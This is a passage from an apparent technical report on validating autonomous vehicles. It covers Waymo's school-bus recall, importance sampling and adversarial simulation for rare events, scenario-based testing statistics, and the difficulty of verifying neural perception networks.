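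In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The agency found that the car, with no safety driver on board, had passed close to children getting off and then driven along the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

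Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that their cars were passing buses more often and traced the behaviour to the faulty August software release. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. Waymo tested the fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, according to its recall report to NHTSA.

The school district in Austin documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district told NHTSA that five of the violations took place in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its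 cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had done so, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass buses illegally. The company filed the recall on 10 December. The cars had received the correction more than three weeks earlier, so the recall required no further work on them.

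Waymo also tested its software with real school buses in Austin that month. By mid-January, the district had confirmed 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

The remote worker's mistake on 12 January, one of the later cases, shows why the fix was hard to judge. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The August fault may have had nothing to do with this incident, so the November correction could have worked as intended without preventing it. The human drivers did no better, but they did not all share software that could repeat the mistake across the country.

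On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's correction was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that followed it. The agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the correction. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

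The fact that most incidents came after the correction is weak evidence about whether it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The following year had about 36 school weeks, at roughly four million miles a week. The fleet drove about eight times as far in school weeks after the correction as before it, so if the correction had made no difference, nearly 90% of the incidents would have come afterwards.

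NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and has said only that "a majority" happened after the recall. The rate per mile could have fallen by about 80%, if that share is 60%, or more than doubled, if it is 95%. Schools may also have watched for Waymo's cars more closely after the problem made the news, which would raise the later count. The cars did keep passing stopped school buses after the recall.

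The school bus fault does not affect the fleet's crash statistics, because Waymo reported no collisions from it. Even if one of these cars had killed a child, the number of crashes with a serious injury or death would have risen only from three to four, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers would and still behave dangerously around school buses.

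Checking the repair requires counting how often the cars meet stopped school buses, as well as how often they pass them. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than one in 10,000 of the stopped buses they meet. By the rule of three, the fleet must meet 30,000 without passing any. At 1,000 a week, this takes 30 school weeks, or most of a school year, and the company will probably have changed the software many times by then.

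A restriction on where the cars may drive is easier to check, because an engineer can confirm that a car stays off a forbidden road without knowing how it would handle a flood there. In 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down and then drive into standing water. According to NHTSA, its interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits and update the maps. When the company lifts a restriction, it again needs to know how the cars will handle the hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to the freeways nine days later, but by autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again.

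## Simulated and staged tests of rare situations

A robotaxi fleet may need most of a school year to encounter the 30,000 stopped school buses that could show a repair has worked. A simulator can produce 30,000 such encounters on demand, and a test track can stage the few dozen most dangerous ones with a real car. Both methods give testers more information per mile than ordinary driving does, but testers have to assume that the simulated and staged situations resemble real ones in what reaches the car's sensors and in how often they happen.

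### Why dangerous situations are rare and varied

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Engineers test both cars for a billion miles and fix every problem that appears. The table adds a third car, whose risk comes half from common surprises and half from rare ones.

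| Kinds of surprise | Kinds seen in a billion miles | Miles between surprises after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 common | nearly all | about 22 billion |
| 100,000 rare | 1% | 1.01 million |
| 50 common and 50,000 rare | nearly all the common ones, 1% of the rare ones | 2.02 million |

The engineers remove practically every common hazard from the third car, but this makes it only twice as safe. Nearly all of its remaining risk comes from kinds of surprise they have never seen, and another billion miles would remove only about 1% of that risk.

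The distribution of rare events has a *heavy tail* when very many of them together account for much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the vehicles and fixing the failures that occur. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides because nobody has measured how much of the risk on real roads comes from these rare events.

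Some rare events are odd in themselves. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, gives the example of someone carrying a disco ball down the street (Tech Brew, 2026). Others are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the pedestrian's sign and drive on when the way is clear, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round.

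In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) think the shape of the tail doesn't matter much. Their "curse of rarity" is that dangerous events are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. This hampers training as well as testing. Liu and Feng show, under simplifying assumptions, that if only one training example in a million is informative, the training program's estimate of how to change each weight has a variance at least a million times larger than if the program ignored the uninformative examples. The problem grows as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

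The two accounts point to different remedies. Testers can generate more dangerous events if those events are merely rare. But if they are also endlessly varied, somebody has to think of them first, and Koopman objects that a simulator or a test track "only tests things you have thought of".

There is some evidence against concentrating on strange events. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan et al., 2025) cites a study in which more than 90% of automated-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. But most crashes are minor, and fatal ones may not follow this pattern. Koopman also counts any situation that is too scarce in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road, so an ordinary-looking crash could still involve an edge case.

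### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes rare events frequent in a test and then corrects the result. Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the test. Testers run n situations drawn from q and give each crash a weight:

estimated crash probability = (1 ÷ n) × Σ I(xᵢ)W(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes in test i and 0 if it doesn't.

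Suppose that one in 10,000 drivers who move into the car's lane does so dangerously close, and that the car crashes in 1% of these dangerous cases. The crash probability is one in a million per lane change, so ordinary testing would need about 100 million lane changes to produce 100 crashes. A simulator that makes half of all lane changes dangerous would produce 100 crashes in 20,000. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

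100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 10⁻⁶

This is the right answer, from 5,000 times fewer tests.

Any error in P changes the estimate by the same factor. If one real lane change in 1,000 is dangerous, rather than one in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more tests won't correct it. Situations that the simulator never generates add nothing to the estimate, even if the car would crash in every one of them.

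The method can also mislead testers when the car fails in situations they didn't expect. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million ordinary lane changes, which doubles the true crash probability to two in a million. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 tests are ordinary lane changes, so there is a 99% chance that none of them reveals the fault and the testers report about one in a million. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 2 would push the estimate to roughly 100 in a million. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that these results average out to the correct value, but testers who run the procedure once will almost certainly report half the true risk.

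On a longer drive with more road users, the weight becomes a product of many ratios, one for each action the simulator has made more or less likely. Liu and Feng's earlier draft, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), notes that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most importance-sampling tests of driverless cars had therefore used short scenes with few moving objects.

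### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended the method to longer drives by training a neural network to control the surrounding traffic. The simulated cars normally behave like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability the network has learned. To make this learning possible, the researchers discarded the uneventful parts of the training data, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

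Their basic test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, they needed 190 million drives to measure the crash rate to within 30%. With the trained traffic, they needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer, and the total distance fell from about 47 million miles to 23,000. The trained traffic caused a crash in about one drive in 300, compared with one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. To correct for this, each crash was weighted to count as about one 20,000th of a crash on average. A simulated German roundabout gave a similar speed-up, and across all their experiments the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

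These speed-ups are measured relative to other simulations. Feng and colleagues built the ordinary traffic from recordings of human drivers, so the results apply to real roads only as far as the simulated traffic is realistic. One version of their training procedure also produced an environment that underestimated the crash rate. They could detect this because they had run 234 million ordinary simulated drives for comparison. Checking an estimate of the death rate in the same way would require far more ordinary drives, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

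Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, turned the method into a test that an outside body could run on any maker's car. They tried it on Autoware.Universe, a free driving program, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed a fault that a fixed list of situations would probably have missed. The program planned a new path and got stuck when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

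The researchers gave the program the exact positions of all other road users instead of making it find them with cameras and lidar. This simplification was reasonable for testing planning, but it left out perception, where neural networks are hardest to validate. The researchers also excluded laps in which the program behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck, although a stranded car can be dangerous.

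The researchers' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times. The researchers had used the same Michigan crash records to set how often the simulated drivers stopped paying attention, so the close match shows that they tuned the simulator successfully. They present the match as confirmation that the traffic is realistic, but a stronger test would be to predict the crash rate in a city whose records they hadn't used.

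### Scenario catalogues and generated worlds

Many testers start from a catalogue of scenarios and make each one more specific in stages. An entry might begin as a sentence such as "a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans". Engineers translate the sentence into a computer-readable form and give each quantity a range, perhaps 15 to 30 mph for the car's speed and 5 to 40 metres for the distance to the pedestrian. A single test then uses one value from each range, such as 25 mph and 12 metres. With ten quantities and ten values for each, there are ten billion possible tests for that one sentence.

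Liu and colleagues used 14 scenarios that represent 71.5% of the crashes in the driving conditions they studied. For the scenario in which another car cuts in, they took 11,701 real examples from a public driving dataset and graded the difficulty of each test by how hard the car had to brake compared with human drivers. The driving program Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 scenarios. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 tests at a crosswalk but failed 26 of 33 tests in which someone crossed elsewhere. In one of these, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and the program braked late and gently.

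Developers can use these results to see what to repair without knowing how often people cross away from a crosswalk. The researchers also staged two of the scenarios on the real track with a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software, using dummies on low robotic platforms. The car passed all ten tests. Even if the ten tests had been drawn at random from such encounters, a car that fails in a quarter of such encounters would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

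Mcity can also surround a real car with virtual traffic. The car drives on an empty track while a computer either adds vehicles to its camera images or sends their positions directly to its software. Adding vehicles to the images also tests perception, but only if the network responds to them as it would to real ones. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites work in which real driving data made virtual tests more realistic.

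Liu and colleagues suggest simulating sensor data with packages such as NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos. They also see promise in *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings how scenes develop and can then generate new ones. They still consider reproducing human driving accurately over long periods a major challenge. A world model's training data may also lack the same rare events as the car's, especially if both datasets come from the same fleet.

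### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that scenario testing cannot yet support a rigorous safety claim because its users cannot say when they have tested enough, how much risk remains, whether their tests improve safety more than ordinary driving would, or how simulator errors affect the result. They borrow a distinction from software engineering between testing to find faults, which can use any inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, and testing to measure reliability, which requires knowing how often each input occurs in use.

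*Dynasto* (2026) describes a fault-finding method that trains one hostile car on a simulated two-lane highway, rewarding it for causing collisions and discouraging behaviour that no real driver would show. A developer can learn a great deal from 500 such collisions but cannot calculate a crash rate from them, because nobody knows how often real drivers behave like the hostile car.

Hand-picking scenarios is not always a better way to find faults than random sampling, either. Suppose testers can run only 10,000 tests and divide them equally among 100 kinds of scenario. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' model to compare this plan with 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from real traffic, for two possible faults.

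| | Fault in a rare scenario | Fault in a common scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario's share of real traffic | 0.01% | 20% |
| Failures when the scenario occurs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures over all scenarios | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that equal shares reveal it | 63% | 10% |
| Chance that random scenarios reveal it | 1% | 86% |

Giving each scenario an equal share of the tests works much better for finding the fault in the rare scenario and much worse for finding the one in the common scenario. Repairing the fault in the common scenario would remove 200 times as much risk as repairing the other, so testers who only counted the faults they found could choose the wrong plan. A company can reduce this danger by combining the two plans.

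Repeating a fixed set of tests becomes less informative over time. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the "pesticide paradox" in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*. Once engineers have fixed every fault that a simulation reveals, the car can get a perfect score and still have faults that appear only in slightly different situations.

### What a claim about the failure rate needs

To turn scenario results into a failure rate, testers multiply the probability of failure in each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs, then add the results:

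overall failure probability = f₁θ₁ + f₂θ₂ + … + fₙθₙ

Here fᵢ is the share of real scenarios of kind i, and θᵢ is the probability that the car fails in one of them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies this approach to a single component. It divides driving conditions by factors such as weather and lighting and estimates failure separately for each combination. For a network that detects people and vehicles, the separate estimates revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

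The frequencies of rare situations have to come from real traffic. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, estimate how often hazards occur from recordings of human drivers. They classify each moment by whether the driver is at an intersection, going fast and braking for a hazard. They predict how often a car will have an accident by combining the frequency of hazards with the chance that the car's perception misses one or detects it late. Such data can be sparse even for common kinds of driving. One transition in their model, from driving fast through an intersection to braking there, occurred only twice in the recordings. A carmaker with a large fleet could collect far more data, as they point out, but it would still have few examples of the rarest hazards.

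Hazards missing from the catalogue can make the test result misleading even if they are very rare. Suppose the catalogue covers all but one mile in 10,000, and the car never kills anyone on the covered miles. If it kills someone once every 9,000 uncovered miles, its overall death rate equals that of human drivers. Popov and colleagues' model contains only hazards that call for braking, so it would omit a danger that the car could avoid only by steering or speeding up. Random road driving includes unlisted hazards at their natural frequency, but testers would have to drive far enough to meet them.

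The sensors and other road users must also be realistic. Tests with a simulated pedestrian who always walks at a constant speed will not show what happens when a real one hesitates. In the catalogue tests by Liu and colleagues, the other vehicles kept a constant speed and did not react to the car, which made the tests easier to reproduce on a track but less like traffic.

Testers also need a justified rule for when to stop. Many stop after covering a chosen percentage of their catalogue, but that percentage depends on how finely they have divided speeds and distances, and Zhao and colleagues note that it does not translate into a level of risk. Zhao and colleagues would instead base the stopping rule on the risk that assessors are willing to accept. Testers can do this with the rule of three, which is also used for road miles, if they draw scenarios at their real frequencies. Simulated miles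 are much cheaper than real ones, but the limit on the failure rate that testers derive from them applies only to the simulated world.

Betschinske and colleagues examined published methods for reducing the road testing needed to measure a car's remaining risk. They asked whether each method's benefit can be calculated, what could invalidate it, which steps are still missing, and whether it works without access to the car's internal software. Several methods looked promising, but all had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. Continental, a car-parts company that would have gained from a more favourable result, funded and took part in the work.

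A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggests that cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises constantly. The usual calculation would give an unfeasible test distance for the more automated cars. Requiring less road testing keeps it feasible, but testers would need other evidence to make up the difference.

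### How closely a simulator matches the road

Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the rate on real roads. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but they reach only 83%. After they improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, and the comparison meets the 95% requirement.

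The near-miss rate estimated from 50,000 simulated scenarios is between 2.7% and 3.0%, but the 500 road scenarios alone support a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%. The extra simulated tests reduced the uncertainty about the simulator but not about the road.

Comparing a simulator with a small road test is a much weaker check for deaths. The road test will almost certainly contain no deaths, so it will agree with a simulator that greatly understates the risk and also produces none. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and how well it was developed. Even when the overall failure rates agree, the simulator may produce the wrong mix of failures, such as too many collisions with parked cars and too few with pedestrians.

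They suggest that an assessor could eventually state a probability that the car is no more dangerous on the road than in the simulator. The conservative formula for software updates would then apply, with the simulated car in place of the old version. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the simulated car is 100 times safer than human drivers and wants 95% confidence that the real car is at least as safe as they are. The table shows how many death-free road miles the real car would still need, assuming the number of death-free simulated miles that helps most.

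| Confidence that the car is no more dangerous on the road | Road miles still needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 16 million |
| 90% | 85 million |
| 80% | 161 million |

Without a simulator, an assessor with 90% confidence in the real car would need 69 million miles of road testing. A very trustworthy simulator could therefore replace about three-quarters of the road test. One that warrants only 90% confidence would not help, because the assessor would do better to rely on direct evidence about the car. A simulator helps only if it warrants more than about 91% confidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence in its predictions about deaths when there are almost no real deaths to compare them with.

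### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so testers would like to use them to predict crashes. They usually define a near miss by a measurement such as the *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Liu and Feng argue in an earlier draft that training data should include near misses as well as crashes, because a network needs examples of successful escapes. Predicting a crash rate from near misses requires assuming that a known fraction of them would end in a crash.

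*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) offers some support for extrapolating from common events to rare ones. A simple formula with one or two parameters fitted the frequency of increasingly risky behaviour in several datasets of human and automated driving, including Waymo's. It also fitted the rare, dangerous behaviour recorded there well. Extending the curve to deaths would go well beyond the recorded events, and a good fit to risky driving doesn't show that the formula describes failures to detect a person.

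Feng and colleagues found that their accelerated tests reproduced the pattern of near misses in ordinary simulated traffic. This is evidence that their weights work, but it does not test whether near misses predict crashes on real roads, because both sets of near misses came from a simulator.

The fraction of near misses that end in a crash can also change with the software. As with disengagements, an update could halve the number of near misses and still make the car more dangerous if it more than doubled the chance that each one kills someone. A test would record too few deaths to show this.

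Analysts may need a simulation to decide whether an event was nearly a crash. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, as they do after a safety driver takes over, and the result depends on their model.

The most dangerous near misses may never be recorded. If a car's perception system fails to detect a pedestrian and the car passes half a metre from her at full speed, the software would not brake for her or log a short time to collision. The company would learn of the near miss only if another sensor recorded it, or if a passenger or the pedestrian reported it.

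## Why a neural network's output is hard to justify

A car may keep no record of a pedestrian it failed to detect, so engineers would like to find such faults by examining the perception network before the car drives, much as aircraft makers study their designs. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can examine a car's neural networks this way because they are opaque.

### What opacity means

A network is *opaque* if an engineer can read every one of its weights and still have no reason to expect correct output on inputs that nobody has tried. A network can be opaque even though the engineer can find its output for any image by running it, and the same image normally gives the same output each time.

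A line of conventional planning code might brake whenever an object in the car's path is closer than the stopping distance plus five metres. An engineer who has tested this line with objects at 10 and 30 metres also knows what it will do at 17.3 metres, because the rule covers every distance. A network that has found the pedestrians in a million test images contains no rule that an engineer can read to predict its output on other images. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, attribute this difference to the fact that engineers design what a conventional program does, but design only how a network learns, not what it will learn.

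### Three checks on a pedestrian detector

In conventional assurance, engineers work out what a system must do to be safe, then check three properties that Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the specification meets the safety requirements, correctness means that the program meets the specification, and innocuity means that anything in the program that no requirement called for does no harm.

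The intent check fails for a pedestrian detector because there is no complete specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that recognising a pedestrian may be inherently impossible to specify, because "pedestrian" is a human category. Even if engineers decided that a child in a pushchair counts and a reflection in a shop window doesn't, they would still have to state how every such case looks to a camera, from any angle, in any light, and half hidden behind a van. A partial specification is possible. The paper's example is that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Software could use that limit to reject some false detections, but not to find pedestrians the network has missed.

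*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) rejects some developers' practice of using training data in place of a specification, because a training set is a finite list of cases, while a useful specification covers a potentially infinite number. A network could give the right answer for every image in the training set and the wrong one for the next image. The training set may also contain errors. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that networks need so many examples that developers often have another AI system label them.

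Without a specification, engineers have nothing to check the network against. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that nobody can fully verify perception and that tests of it are in general incomplete. Engineers can still check the conventional software that runs the network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues used a standard bug-finding tool on the code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The tool found memory leaks and, in a demonstration program, a possible conflict between displaying an image and processing it. A fault like that could make the detector miss an object even if its weights were perfect, so the analysis is worth doing, but it doesn't examine the weights.

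To check innocuity, engineers trace each part of a program to a requirement and examine whatever is left over, such as library functions the program doesn't need. They can't do this with a neural network's weights, because each weight may affect many outputs and none belongs to a particular requirement. Suppose most pedestrians in the training images are on crosswalks, and the network has learned to give a higher pedestrian score when it detects white stripes. This helps on test images from the same streets but harms detection on roads without crosswalks. Because the weights aren't labelled by what they detect, an engineer reading them wouldn't see which ones to remove.

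### Why code coverage says little

Testers of critical software also measure how much of a program their tests exercise. One demanding measure, *modified condition/decision coverage*, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the code brakes when an object is both close and in the car's path, testers need one pair of tests that differ only in the object's distance and another that differ only in whether it is in the path. If a pair is missing, the testers know which condition they still need to test.

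*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) argues that this coverage measure is either trivial to satisfy or practically impossible for a neural network. If each unit applies a smooth function such as the inverse tangent, the code contains no decisions, and testing a single image achieves full coverage. If each unit instead outputs zero whenever its total is negative, every unit contains a decision, and each one doubles the number of possible combinations. A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

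Researchers have adapted coverage measures to neural networks, such as the number of units that the tests activate. But *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) objects that units lack the clear meaning that variables have in a program. A test set that activates more units may therefore be no better evidence of safety.

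### Proving a property for every input

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tested. Suppose a tiny network takes one number x between 0 and 1, which represents the free space in the next lane, and outputs a sideways speed y in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The quick method is to work out the limits of each unit separately. Since h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, y is at most 1. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because h₁ cannot be 1 while h₂ is 0. The engineer therefore splits the range at 0.5, where h₂ switches on:

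- If x is at most 0.5, then h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is above 0.5, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds for all of the infinitely many values of x. The best current solvers work similarly, calculating limits and splitting the problem where the limits are too loose. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

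Cheng and colleagues applied formal verification to small networks whose output is a suggested motion for a car on a highway. The networks had 84 inputs, including the car's own speed and details of the nearest vehicles. The researchers wanted to prove that a network would never output a high leftward speed when another vehicle was on the left. For a network with four layers of ten units, a solver took about five seconds to find the highest leftward speed the network could output in that situation. With 60 units per layer, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second.

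This property could be stated because the inputs already described the other vehicles. The same is true of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 units, and engineers could write exact properties for them because conventional software already did the same job using a large table. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues expect that a planning network that works from a list of objects might be verifiable in this way. A network that works from camera images receives only pixels, so it has no input such as "vehicle on the left" for a property to refer to.

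### Stability around one image

For networks that interpret images, researchers usually verify *stability* instead. They take one image x and a small number ε, and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

They chose this property because networks can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in an image. Someone who knows how a network works can often alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives it a completely different label. Bloomfield and Rushby describe patterns that disrupt a given network on any image, and small stickers that make it misread a real traffic sign. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues reply that an attacker could more easily cover the sign. But even if nobody attacks the car, testers cannot assume that an image will get the right label because very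 similar images did.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that formal methods could verify networks with few inputs but not those that cars need for perception. The table shows some of the networks from an annual contest for solvers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The solvers did not necessarily prove every property.

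| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice it gives |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels |
| VGG-16, a general image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

The winning solver settled 3,164 problems in the competition's main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. So a network's size alone no longer rules out attempting a proof. But the tasks were much simpler than driving. The competition's object detector, a cut-down version of YOLO, took images of 52 by 52 pixels. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested on street scenes took images of 1,024 by 1,024, with nearly 400 times as many pixels.

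Making a network provably stable can also make it less accurate. For the competition, one organiser trained classifiers on small photographs in ten categories, using a method that makes networks easier to verify. One network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, but a solver could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the label was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

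The proofs also depend on the solvers being correct. The solver that placed fourth in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Solvers also usually assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

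Even a flawless proof of stability would not show that the network is accurate. A network that output "no pedestrian" for every image would be perfectly stable. If engineers prove stability around an image that the network labels correctly, they know that it also labels near copies of that image correctly, but the proof does not cover an image of a person in a different coat. One set of problems in the competition allowed the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 25 mph covers in about a millionth of a second.

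Some researchers choose properties closer to accuracy. In another set of problems, a second neural network generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the solver tries to prove that the estimated distance is nearly right for every image generated within a small range. This property matters to drivers, but it covers only the images the generator can produce, so engineers would also have to show that these match what real cameras record.

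### Confidence scores on unfamiliar scenes

Detectors usually attach a score between 0 and 1 to each object, and it is tempting to treat 0.99 as a 99% chance of being right. Suppose a simple detector learns to separate pedestrians from cars using only x, the height of an object divided by its width:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4(x − 1.5)))

A standing pedestrian three times as tall as wide scores 0.998, and a car half as tall as wide scores 0.018. Lamp posts and people lying in the road were missing from the detector's training data. A lamp post 30 times as tall as wide scores so close to 1 that a computer would round it to exactly 1. A person lying in the road, with a height-to-width ratio of 0.3, scores 0.008, lower than the car. The scores indicate the most certainty for the objects least like the training data, because a score depends on how far an object lies from the learned boundary. Real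 networks use far more features, but their scores can mislead for the same reason.

Developers can *calibrate* the confidence scores by adjusting them until they match how often the network is right on test data. Calibrated scores are right on average but can still be badly wrong in rare conditions. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 objects a score of 0.99 and gets 100 of them wrong, as the score implies. If 100 of the 10,000 objects are in unfamiliar scenes and the detector gets 60 of those wrong, a score of 0.99 in an unfamiliar scene means only a 40% chance of being right.

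Bensalem and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty that a single score can combine. An image may be ambiguous, such as a dark shape in fog that two people would label differently, and more training won't resolve it. Or the image may be clear but unlike anything in the training data, in which case more examples could help. Ideally, the detector's output would show the planner which kind of uncertainty is present. If the detector doesn't propose an object, the planner doesn't get even a low score to act on.

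### Estimating perception quality on the road

CUBICS, the 2026 method by Herd and colleagues, uses a detector's record instead of the detector's own scores to make separate failure estimates for different conditions. In their test on labelled street images, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. It found 58% of the people in rain at night, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For the foggy conditions, CUBICS gives an estimated detection rate of 25%, with a warning that the data are scarce. With only 22 observations, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 44%.

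The detector has to find each person in a single image, while a car takes many images as it approaches, so these figures do not mean that a car would hit a third of the people it meets. Pooling all the data gave the same overall 65% but made it look about 20 times more certain, because the pooled calculation left out the large uncertainty about rare conditions.

A company could update such estimates while its cars drive, and keep the cars out of fog if the estimate for fog stayed low. But updating the estimates requires knowing when the detector has missed a person. The dataset's labels provided this information in the experiment, but on the road it would have to come from another sensor or a later review. The car's driving conditions must also be identified correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.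 Even a good average for fog does not show whether the detector has just missed the pedestrian in front of the car.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that current networks work backwards from an image to the objects that caused it, which is inherently difficult. They suggest instead checking perception continuously by using the local model to predict what the sensors will report next. A large difference between the prediction and the actual reading would be a sign that the model is wrong. They see this as a longer-term research direction.

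### Looking for reasons inside the network

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to work out what parts of a network represent. Cheng and colleagues wanted engineers to link each unit to the feature that activates it, much as they trace code to requirements, but only partly achieved this with the tools available in 2017. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that researchers had made progress in linking concepts to clusters of units, but thought this still fell some way short of the understanding needed for assurance.

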